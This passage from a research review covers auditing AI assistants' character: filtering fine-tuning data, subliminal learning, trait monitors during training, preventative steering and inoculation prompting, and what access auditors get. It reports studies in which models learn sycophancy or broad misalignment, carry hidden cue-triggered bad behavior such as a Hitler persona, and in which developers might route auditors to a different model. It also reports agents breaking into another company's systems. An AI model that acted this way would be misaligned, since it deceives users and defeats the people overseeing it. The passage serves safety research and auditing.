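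Data attribution has done better at the harder task of ranking examples that are all bad. Jaburi and colleagues proposed using it against emergent misalignment in 2025. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth that influence functions ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a harmful-text classifier rated most harmful had no significant effect. A judge model that scored examples on qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence also ranked them less well than influence functions did.

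The most influential examples differed between models. On car advice, influence scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice some of the correlations were negative. Repeated runs of a single model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A judge gives an example the same score whichever model will train on it, so it can't capture these differences. A projection difference could capture them because developers compute it from their own model, but Paulo and colleagues didn't test this. Their influence scores needed a model that had already become misaligned, so they can't replace screening before training.

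A judge is the better first choice for a developer that wants to separate clearly bad examples from good ones. The readout would be worth adding if it flagged examples that the judge passes and retraining showed that those examples change the model's character.

### Few harmful examples among many

Kowal's and Rosser's teams filtered mixtures in which half the examples were bad. Bad examples usually make up a far smaller share of real data, which makes false alarms a bigger problem.

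Suppose 1% of a million examples are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 58,500 examples, 9,000 harmful and 49,500 harmless, so only about 15% of the flagged examples are harmful. Another 1,000 harmful examples stay in the data. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of the harmless examples instead, it would flag 13,950 examples in total, and about 65% of them would be harmful.

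Deleting everything the filter flags would remove 5% of the developer's good data, which may be acceptable. The loss would matter more if the false alarms were concentrated in one kind of text, such as fiction with villains or conversations in which the assistant talks someone out of violence.

The developer could also run a judge model on the flagged examples. At the price per example that Goodfire paid, judging the 58,500 flagged examples would cost about $77, and judging the whole million would cost about $1,300, so saving money is a weak reason to judge only the flagged ones. It makes more sense to score every example with both the readout and the judge, and look closely at those where the two results differ.

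### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering works only if removing a limited number of examples removes the trait. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the Goodfire method to sycophancy and removed 60,000 preference examples, twice as many as Goodfire removed, but sycophancy did not fall. The paper concludes that the training signal for sycophancy is spread thinly through the data.

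Rosser and Lee found the same problem with most of the ordinary assistant behaviors they studied. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, then removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest for a behavior and retrained. Refusal fell, but most of the other behaviors fell no more than they did after random removal. About 0.2% of the examples used "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Deleting the bold formatting from the training replies didn't reduce the share of the model's replies that used it.

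Training on coding problems alone also brought out all of these behaviors except refusal, some more weakly. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits, and that almost any assistant-style training brings that character out. They used a small sample of the data and a light form of fine-tuning, so filtering might work better in a full run. But flattery may be part of the default character of the developer's assistant, and if it is, no small set of examples causes it.

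Some training data can give a model a trait without showing any sign of it. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model that started from the same weights acquires the trait by training on that text. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that this happens even after a filter has removed every recognizable trace of the trait.

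*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested whether activations reveal such data before training. The researchers steered teacher models toward an animal, such as cats, and had them write number lists. They ran the original model on 512 of these lists and 512 ordinary ones. The difference in average activation between the two sets was unrelated to the animal's direction, even though the researchers knew which direction to check. The gradients showed the animal in one small model and more weakly in another, but not when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. A projection difference based on the same kind of activations would probably miss this data too.

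Egan and colleagues search for a trait without having to name it. They fine-tune copies of a model, each on a different dataset from the same teacher model, and look for a change in the weights that all the copies share. The method recovered hidden animal preferences, but it requires several training runs before the developer learns anything.

### How far a trait spreads

Even an accurate score for a dataset doesn't show in which situations the trait will appear. If only the legal advice in the training data is sycophantic, the model might flatter users who ask about contracts but stay candid about everything else.

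Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this spread in five models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain and had a judge model measure how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings to get a range of rates. Across models and settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line:

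$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6 for a pair of domains. If 84% of replies in the trained domain are unsafe, the position for the other domain is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of about 54%. If training is weaker and the rate in the trained domain is 50%, the rate in the other domain is about 31%.

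When Mukherjee and colleagues used the line fitted on some models to predict another model's rates, the median $R^2$ was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Among the exceptions was OLMo, whose unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medical questions much less than other models' did.

For sycophancy, the line was close to $p_{\text{other}} = p_{\text{trained}}$. Models trained to flatter users about legal matters flattered them about as often on finance, security and sports. A sycophantic slice of data is therefore likely to affect the whole assistant, so the developer can't dismiss a high projection difference just because the slice covers a single subject.

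For the most part, changing settings such as the learning rate made a trait spread less only when the model also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice in models that had learned it well, but made little difference for sycophancy.

This method predicts one behavioral rate from another that has to be measured after training. No one seems to have tested whether projection differences can predict the measured rate well enough to forecast the spread before training.

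### Watching the model during training

A developer that can't rule out bad data in advance can take readouts during training. In the trait-space monitoring study, Nghiem and colleagues saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every ten training steps. They ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations at the last token, and measured how far the average had moved along seven trait directions since the start of training. For each model, they used runs on four datasets to train a predictor that estimated the rate of misaligned replies from these seven changes. A predicted rate above 6% counted as an alarm.

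Tests of the monitor on three other datasets covered 468 checkpoints from four models. Of these, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that a judge model rated more than 6% of their replies as misaligned.

| Readout | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
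| Seven unrelated concepts | Random forest | 36.9% | not given here |

The seven traits predicted clearly better than a single "evil" direction when the predictor was a random forest, which can learn thresholds and combinations. With a linear predictor, they missed more dangerous checkpoints than the "evil" direction did. The advantage therefore comes from the pattern across traits, and a developer that only added up the seven readings would lose most of it. Directions for unrelated concepts such as humor and formality did much worse, so the choice of traits also matters.

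The gap in false-alarm rates would matter more in ordinary use, where dangerous checkpoints are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. At these error rates, the seven-trait monitor would catch about 98 and raise 198 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be correct. The "evil" direction would catch about 96 and raise over 2,500 false alarms, so fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct.

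Harmless training also moves a model along these directions. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the readings 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. The seven-trait monitor still distinguished the two because the readings moved in different patterns. It missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%.

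The monitor gave little advance warning. In 24 runs in which the model became dangerous, the alarm came before the dangerous behavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. Because the monitor takes little compute, it is most useful for deciding when to run a full behavioral test.

The monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on calibration. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, the random forest trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration with runs from that model, it missed 16.4%. A monitor calibrated on light fine-tuning missed about a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the weights. Because the monitor measures change from the starting point, it failed to detect misalignment that was already present at the start, and recalibration didn't make it reliable in that case. The developer needs to test the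 starting model's behavior before treating a flat reading as reassuring.

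## Does steering during fine-tuning keep a trait from being learned?

A developer may want to train on data that would also teach its assistant a bad habit. The examples may be too valuable to delete, or the habit may be spread so thinly through them that removing flagged examples doesn't help. Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, lets the developer keep the data. It adds the unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it once training ends. Although this pushes the model toward a trait such as flattery or malice throughout training, the finished model often has less of the trait than it would have had otherwise.

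### Why adding a trait can prevent it

During fine-tuning, the activation at the chosen layer becomes

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

where $v_\ell$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The developer then deploys the model without the vector. Steering at use does the reverse: the developer fine-tunes normally and then subtracts $\alpha\, v_\ell$ whenever the model writes.

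In the earlier business-plan example, the training reply projected at 5.0 on the sycophancy direction and the model's own reply at 2.2. Suppose the training error depends only on this gap. If the weights produce a projection of $s$, the data call for $t$, and the vector has length 1, the error is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s + \alpha - t)^2$$

which is smallest when $s = t - \alpha$. Without steering, training raises $s$ from 2.2 to 5.0. With a strength of 2.8, the vector makes up the whole difference and the weights have no reason to change. With a strength of 4, the steered model is more sycophantic than the data, so training lowers $s$ to 1.0 and the finished model flatters less than the original did.

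In this simple case, subtracting 2.8 after training would also bring the projection back to 2.2. But in a real model, other computations use the same activations, and subtracting a vector after training disturbs those computations in every reply. Preventative steering disturbs them only during training, when the weights can still adapt.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by training Qwen 2.5 7B on openly evil replies. A judge model scored the trained model at 91.7 out of 100 for evil without steering and 33.3 with steering at layer 20 and a strength of 2. Steering with a random vector of the same length hardly lowered the score. They also measured the direction in which training would move the activations. Before steering, it pointed slightly toward evil (an average cosine of 0.012 with the persona vector), and with steering it pointed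 slightly away (−0.021).

They then changed this part of the training signal directly, without steering. Forcing it to point away from evil for one pass through the data cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it toward evil while the model trained on ordinary data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, but the replies became much less coherent.

However, the explanation is incomplete. When Grant and colleagues removed the signal along the persona vector, the model still reached an evil score of 89.6, so it could learn the trait without any push in that direction. If the vector only supplied the shift needed to fit the data, it should also reduce the model's error on the data, but it did so only at strengths up to about 1. At a strength of 2, the error was higher than with no steering, yet the evil score kept falling as the strength rose, from 63.3 at a strength of 1 to 2.8 at a strength of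 9. Steering that works well seems to push the model further than it needs to go to fit the data, as in the example with a strength of 4.

Strong steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil replies in capital letters so that the model could also learn a harmless habit from the same data. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's output was in capitals, compared with 50.8% at a steering strength of 2.

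### New facts and harmless data

Two members of Chen's team published a follow-up in September 2025 that tested whether preventative steering could keep a model from hallucinating more as it learned new facts. Training on new facts could teach a model to make things up, because a true fact it has never seen looks much like an invented one. The model would not have written either one before training.

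They collected 1,000 facts newer than Qwen 2.5 7B's training data, turned each into 20 question-and-answer conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. Its accuracy on reworded questions about the facts rose from about 6% to 93%. They then applied each kind of steering at every layer, just strongly enough to bring the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Accuracy on the new facts was 79% with preventative steering (strength 1.25) and 37% with steering at use (strength 2.0). Steering at use also substantially lowered scores on MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions, while preventative steering largely preserved them.

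Preventative steering still reduced accuracy by 14 points on the facts that the training was meant to teach. A developer that badly wants to avoid hallucination may accept that loss.

The follow-up also trained the model on correct medical answers and on answers it had written itself, neither of which should teach it a bad trait. Preventative steering barely changed MMLU accuracy. The evil score stayed at about zero, while the sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero. These drops look like overshooting, because the data did not push the model toward either trait. Preventative steering evidently changes a model even when the training data should not teach it a bad trait, though the lower sycophancy score is probably welcome.

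### Side effects on refusal

The follow-up measured traits and general knowledge but not whether the model still refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, steering at one layer with strengths from 0 to 3. Training without steering raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 out of 100. The table shows the trait scores at strength 3. It also shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, that succeeded without steering and at strength 3.

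| Model | Trait | Trait score with steering | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2% → 6.3% |

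Steering had little effect on general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy varying by at most 2.1 points as the strength changed. But steering only partly suppressed the traits, and steering against hallucination changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still had hallucination scores above 96.

The drop in successful attacks may partly be a real improvement. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, since far more attacks succeeded after training on them than after training on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may mostly have counteracted this damage. The overlap between trait and refusal directions could also have contributed to the drop. But Tang and colleagues tested only unsafe requests, so the steered models may have begun refusing harmless ones too.

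For sycophancy, the side effects of steering depended on the test. Steering left Qwen 14B's HarmBench result unchanged but raised the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled on XSTest from 42% to 59%. Llama did slightly worse on HarmBench and slightly better on XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences could be noise, but a developer who checked only HarmBench would have missed the 17-point rise on XSTest.

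Steering a model during use can have similar hidden side effects. Goyal and Daumé found in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that steering reduced needless refusals without much harm to general abilities, but made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Why the results differ

In the follow-up, preventative steering returned Qwen 7B's hallucination score to its original level. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, the same model still scored 77.3 when steered at more than twice the nominal strength. This difference has at least three possible explanations.

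The follow-up steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered only layer 16 for hallucination. Later layers receive what earlier ones add, so the effects of steering at many layers can accumulate. A strength of 1.25 at every layer may therefore be a larger intervention than a strength of 3 at one layer. A model steered at one layer may also learn the trait in ways that the steering doesn't affect. Grant and colleagues also steered one layer of the same model, and hallucination fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

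The training data also differed greatly. The follow-up trained on true facts, so any hallucination was a side effect, whereas every example in the audit was meant to show the trait. Grant and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters a lot. With the same vector, layer and strength, steering cut the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 when the training replies were moderately evil, but only from 91.7 to 33.3 when they were intensely evil.

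The audit used steering strengths only up to 3. Grant and colleagues needed a strength of 9 at one layer to bring the evil score below 3, so stronger steering might have suppressed the audit's traits further. It might also have blocked more of the useful learning, as it did with the capital letters.

No published experiment on hallucination seems to have changed these things one at a time. Fine-tuning on the audit's data with steering at every layer would be a good start, and would also show whether such steering changes refusal, which the follow-up leaves open.

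### Removing the direction instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the opposite approach. Instead of adding the unwanted direction during training, it removes that part of the activation:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - QQ^{\top} h_\ell$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the unwanted concept. If the only direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3, 4, 1) becomes (0, 0, 1), as does any other activation that differs from it only along that direction. The model therefore can't use an activation's position along this direction to fit the data, and training gets no signal through it. As in preventative steering, the developer stops intervening after training.

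Concept ablation and preventative steering can overlap. If a model's activations normally have a negative projection onto a sycophancy direction, meaning they lean toward candor, setting the projection to zero pushes them toward sycophancy, much as preventative steering does. The concept ablation team later separated the effect of changing the activations from the effect of blocking the training signal. Changing the activations alone worked nearly as well as the full method in one model but had no effect in another, where most of the benefit came from blocking the signal.

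Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared several methods in nine setups where the data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together, such as writing in French and giving dangerous advice. On average, preventative steering balanced keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than concept ablation did. But the results varied greatly between setups, and Riché and colleagues found the directions for concept ablation differently from the original method, so this is weak evidence for a general ranking.

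### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting uses words instead of a vector. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. Two separate 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. Wichers and colleagues give an explanation much like the formula above for preventative steering. If training takes a trait to whatever level the rewards or labels favor, a prompt that already produces that level leaves little for the weights to learn. Consistent with this, they found that prompts that drew out more of the trait before training suppressed it better afterwards. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts on the original model, without a fine-tuning run for each.

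Inoculation prompting requires no access to activations, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. In three of Riché and colleagues' setups, the prompt could not reliably elicit the unwanted behavior. For example, one model refused to write hate speech, and inoculation prompting then failed to prevent it from learning to do so. Preventative steering worked well in two of these three setups.

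Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts reduced the model's error on evil data, which fits the idea that the prompt already elicits the behavior in the data. They also trained an already evil model further on evil data. Compared with undefended training, preventative steering lowered its evil score by 61 points, while a set of three alternating inoculation prompts lowered it by less than 1. Steering may therefore help more than inoculation prompts when a developer's assistant already flatters users.

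Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested both methods on Qwen 7B with insecure code and bad legal, medical or security advice. Preventative steering with an "evil" vector cut misaligned replies to general questions by 97% on average, while inoculation prompting cut them by 32–52%, depending on the data. But steering also kept the model from fully learning the training data. After training on bad legal advice, the model gave misaligned legal answers 3.9% of the time with steering and 22.7% without it. That would be welcome for bad advice, but it is another sign that steering can block narrow learning along with the broad trait. Steering did not hurt performance on harmless tasks, and it raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%.

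In reinforcement learning, however, steering interfered with learning the task. Kaczér and colleagues rewarded a small model for solving math problems, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting did no harm. A model in reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts, so the vector probably made those attempts worse and left few correct answers to reward. The experiment covered one small model and one task, but it matters for sycophancy because the GPT-4o update that flattered users had added a reward based on their clicks.

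Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, choosing ones to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did. Adding 5% of such data cut misaligned replies by 94%, and the model still learned its task. However, mixing in good data can hide a trait instead of removing it.

### Bad behavior that appears only in some contexts

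In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three looked successful on standard test questions, but bad behavior returned when the prompt resembled the training data or the inoculation prompt.

For example, GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of its replies to the test questions were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, but 0.41% of replies were still misaligned with the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without a system prompt.

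After inoculation prompting, even an instruction against a trait sometimes triggered it. One dataset contained 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. After training without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, and most of the resulting models rarely or never gave that name without a system prompt. With the same instruction restored, they gave it nearly every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many cases, though the rates varied widely between training runs. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt acted as triggers.

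Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad data either by changing its behavior everywhere or by learning to behave badly when certain cues are present. The three interventions reduce the first kind of learning more than the second. Training on the model's own replies or including its reasoning in the data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A prompt that asks for bad behavior can produce it without revealing a hidden trait, so bad behavior is more worrying when the prompt is harmless. Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" easily brought out misalignment in inoculated models, but Riché and colleagues found that such prompts could have some effect even on models fine-tuned only on safe data.

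Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering. A user can't type a vector into a prompt, so the method leaves no instruction that someone could repeat. But Grant and colleagues found that their steered models' behavior also depended on context. Most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. A developer who tested with another prompt would have thought that steering had worked almost completely.

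Riché and colleagues tried to avoid prompt triggers by training a small set of added weights, called an inoculation adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. They kept the adapter attached and frozen while the model learned its task, then removed it. The simplest version left far fewer triggers than inoculation prompting. It also suppressed unwanted traits more strongly, but kept less of the wanted ones.

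### Checking the result without the training direction

After preventative steering, a model's activations along the direction used for steering are weak evidence of whether the trait is gone, because training pushed against that particular direction. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, the steered model's activations lay 7.0 units lower along the evil vector than the original model's, which would suggest that it had become less evil than before training. But the judge still gave its replies an evil score of 33.3. The model trained with inoculation prompts had nearly the same score, 31.6, but its activations lay 2.2 units higher than the original's.

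A model can also learn the trait through other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used an autoencoder to find 20 features that controlled emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the model on bad financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction. After one pass through the data, a strong penalty cut misaligned replies from 40% to 2.8%. When they kept training, misalignment returned even under strong penalties. They found other features at the same layer that could now produce the behavior, and penalizing these as well reduced misalignment again. A readout limited to the original 20 features could have missed the return.

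Rebuilding the persona vector with reworded prompts would not make it independent enough of the old one. Nghiem and colleagues reworded prompts and got directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. If steering had moved the activations only along the old direction, lowering them by 7.0 units, they would still drop by about 6.2 units along a new direction that similar to the old one.

The developer could instead fine-tune a second copy of its assistant on the same data without steering, and have people rate that copy's ordinary replies for flattery. Subtracting the mean activation on candid replies from the mean on flattering ones would give a direction for sycophancy as this data teaches it, without asking the model to act sycophantic. The developer could then project the steered assistant's activations onto this new direction. This requires another training run, and the new direction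 could still overlap with the old one, so the developer should first check the cosine similarity between them.

The main test should still be how the assistant behaves. People should rate its replies in fresh conversations, including some that share the subject, format and system prompt of the training data. The developer should separately test whether it refuses harmful and harmless requests. If the new readout has risen but the ratings have not, the developer should try more contexts that resemble the training data before deciding the readout is wrong.

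## Who has the access needed to run each kind of audit?

The developer can run all of these checks on its own assistant, but its customers and regulators may not want to rely on the results it reports. Anyone who can send the assistant messages can give it a questionnaire or rate its replies. An outsider needs the developer's cooperation to take an activation readout, unless the developer has published the model's weights.

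### What each score requires

An auditor can collect self-report scores and rate behavior from the model's replies alone, as long as they can set the system prompt and start fresh conversations. An API (an interface through which programs send text to a model) normally allows both.

An auditor running an activation readout needs the model's activations over each reply, and also needs its activations on the persona prompts to build the trait direction. Once the auditor has chosen a layer, the activations from that layer are enough. For the steering test, the auditor must also be able to change the activations while the model writes.

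To screen training data with the projection difference, an auditor needs the data and the model's activations from before training. Preventative steering requires control of the training run, so an outsider can only test the trained model or review the developer's records.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count observing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access.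 By that standard, an auditor who wants only an activation readout needs grey-box access, which is much less than access to the weights.

| | Questionnaire and rated behavior | Activation readout | Data screening and preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contracted auditor | Yes | If the contract allows it | Can review the developer's work if the contract allows it |
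| Government institute | Yes, sometimes before release | If the developer agrees | Can review the developer's work if the developer agrees |
| Outside researcher with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the researcher's own fine-tuning |
| Ordinary API user | Yes, for released models | No | No |

Some developers let API users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5. These users could still screen training data with a judge model and try inoculation prompting, since neither requires access to activations.

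*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decide how much access outside evaluators get and often limit it to a black-box API. Evaluators also get little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

A government institute may have more bargaining power than a private auditor, but it isn't necessarily more independent. The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence.

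### Are replies enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that replies alone can't support a rigorous audit. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the tests can change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. When an auditor does find a problem, the replies reveal little about its cause.

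One of their examples is a sycophantic model that slants its answers toward the user's politics. An auditor who can see only the model's replies can collect many unslanted answers, but the next one might be slanted. An auditor who can also read the activations could train a classifier on them to tell whether the user had said they were conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model would be unlikely to slant its answers that way.

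If a classifier couldn't detect a user's stated politics in the model's activations, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't pander, but auditors will rarely get this result. A capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact, whether or not it panders, so the classifier would usually succeed. Its success wouldn't show that the model panders, because Kumar and colleagues found that activations can contain information that has little effect on a model's replies. The auditor would have to go back to rating replies.

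*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it is the minimum an informative audit needs, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. The last claim holds only if the auditor tests the same system that customers use, under similar conditions.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured what deeper access adds by training small classifiers to detect lies told by four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 labeled transcripts but no activations, a classifier ranked a random lie above a random honest reply 90% of the time on average. With activations from one layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 92%, and 3,000 gave 98%. Each additional layer added a percentage point or less. For one of the models,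 Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing activations.

These results support giving auditors access to activations, but the advantage was much less reliable on new kinds of lies. With all the layers and all the data, the average fell from 99% on the kind of lie used for training to 67% on other kinds, and on one kind, more access made detection worse. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive in a system prompt, so even an auditor with full access could build a readout that works mainly on lies told under instruction.

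Replies matter more than activations in an audit of character, because an auditor needs them to check the activation readout. Activations are most useful when they reveal a change that the auditor's prompts missed, as OpenAI's toxic persona feature did.

### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers worry that auditors could leak what they learn or use it to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to the next token can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

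Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with confidentiality agreements, training and rules on conflicts of interest. They also point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be a greater source of leaks than auditors. The risk depends on what the developer shares. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, but some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights.

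Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, because findings could reveal trade secrets. A published readout is hard to interpret without knowing which layer and prompts were used and how the result was checked. Before starting, an auditor should therefore settle which of these details it may publish.

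Computing time is a weak objection to readouts, at least for small models. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, readouts for the Big Five traits took about two GPU-hours per model on RTX 4090 graphics cards, including the persona replies and the judging, for models with 7 to 8 billion weights. At that rate, one card could measure the developer's 60 fine-tuned versions in five days. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly ten times as much arithmetic per token, so it might take about 20 GPU-hours, spread over several cards because it wouldn't fit on one.

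Staff time probably costs more. The developer's engineers have to set up secure access and supervise it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the people with the right experience may be too busy. The auditor has to pay people to rate replies.

### Sharing activations without handing over the model

The auditor can send its code to the developer, who runs it and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access when the auditor can run any analysis but can't copy the weights. In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the code on a mock model and mock data, then submits it to run on the real ones. With this access, an auditor could build its own sycophancy direction, steer with it and run all the usual controls. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer ran the code unchanged on the right model.

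A narrower interface could return only projections. The auditor would submit flattering and candid replies, and the developer's machines would compute the difference between the two sets' mean activations. For each new reply, the auditor would receive one number, the projection of the reply's activation onto that difference. The auditor could test the readout against people's ratings and build comparison directions from other texts or shuffled labels, but couldn't steer the model or investigate an odd reading by looking at the rest of the activation.

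Such an interface has to limit how many directions an auditor can use. If an activation $a$ has $d$ numbers, then projections along $d$ independent directions,

$$s_k = u_k \cdot a, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d,$$

are enough to work out all of $a$. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a limit of 300 directions per text would leave room for plenty of controls while revealing about 7% of the activation's dimensions. The interface would also have to stop the auditor from sending the same text again with 300 new directions.

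On-site access is more flexible because the auditor, working in a secure room at the developer's offices, can change the analysis along the way. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 experts. But auditors on site may still get little access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluation organization METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

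The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered more access, saying they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). An open letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements in response.

An auditor who can't access a closed assistant's activations can feed its replies to an open-weight model and take readouts from that model instead. This needs no permission, but it verifies nothing about the closed assistant's activations. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* suggests distilling a closed model into an open one, which means training the open model to imitate it. The copy might flatter users in the same way, but readouts from it still wouldn't measure the closed model's activations.

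### Did the auditor test the right model?

A developer could send an auditor's questions to a more candid version of its assistant, and the replies would look normal. Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers to test a related kind of cheating, in which the developer reported the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers detected this no better than chance, however much data they had. Access to all the internal layers raised the detection score from 50% to roughly 69% on average. A language model's replies contain much more information than a yes or no, so the same trick might be easier to catch. Still, the experiment suggests that activations are harder to fake than answers.

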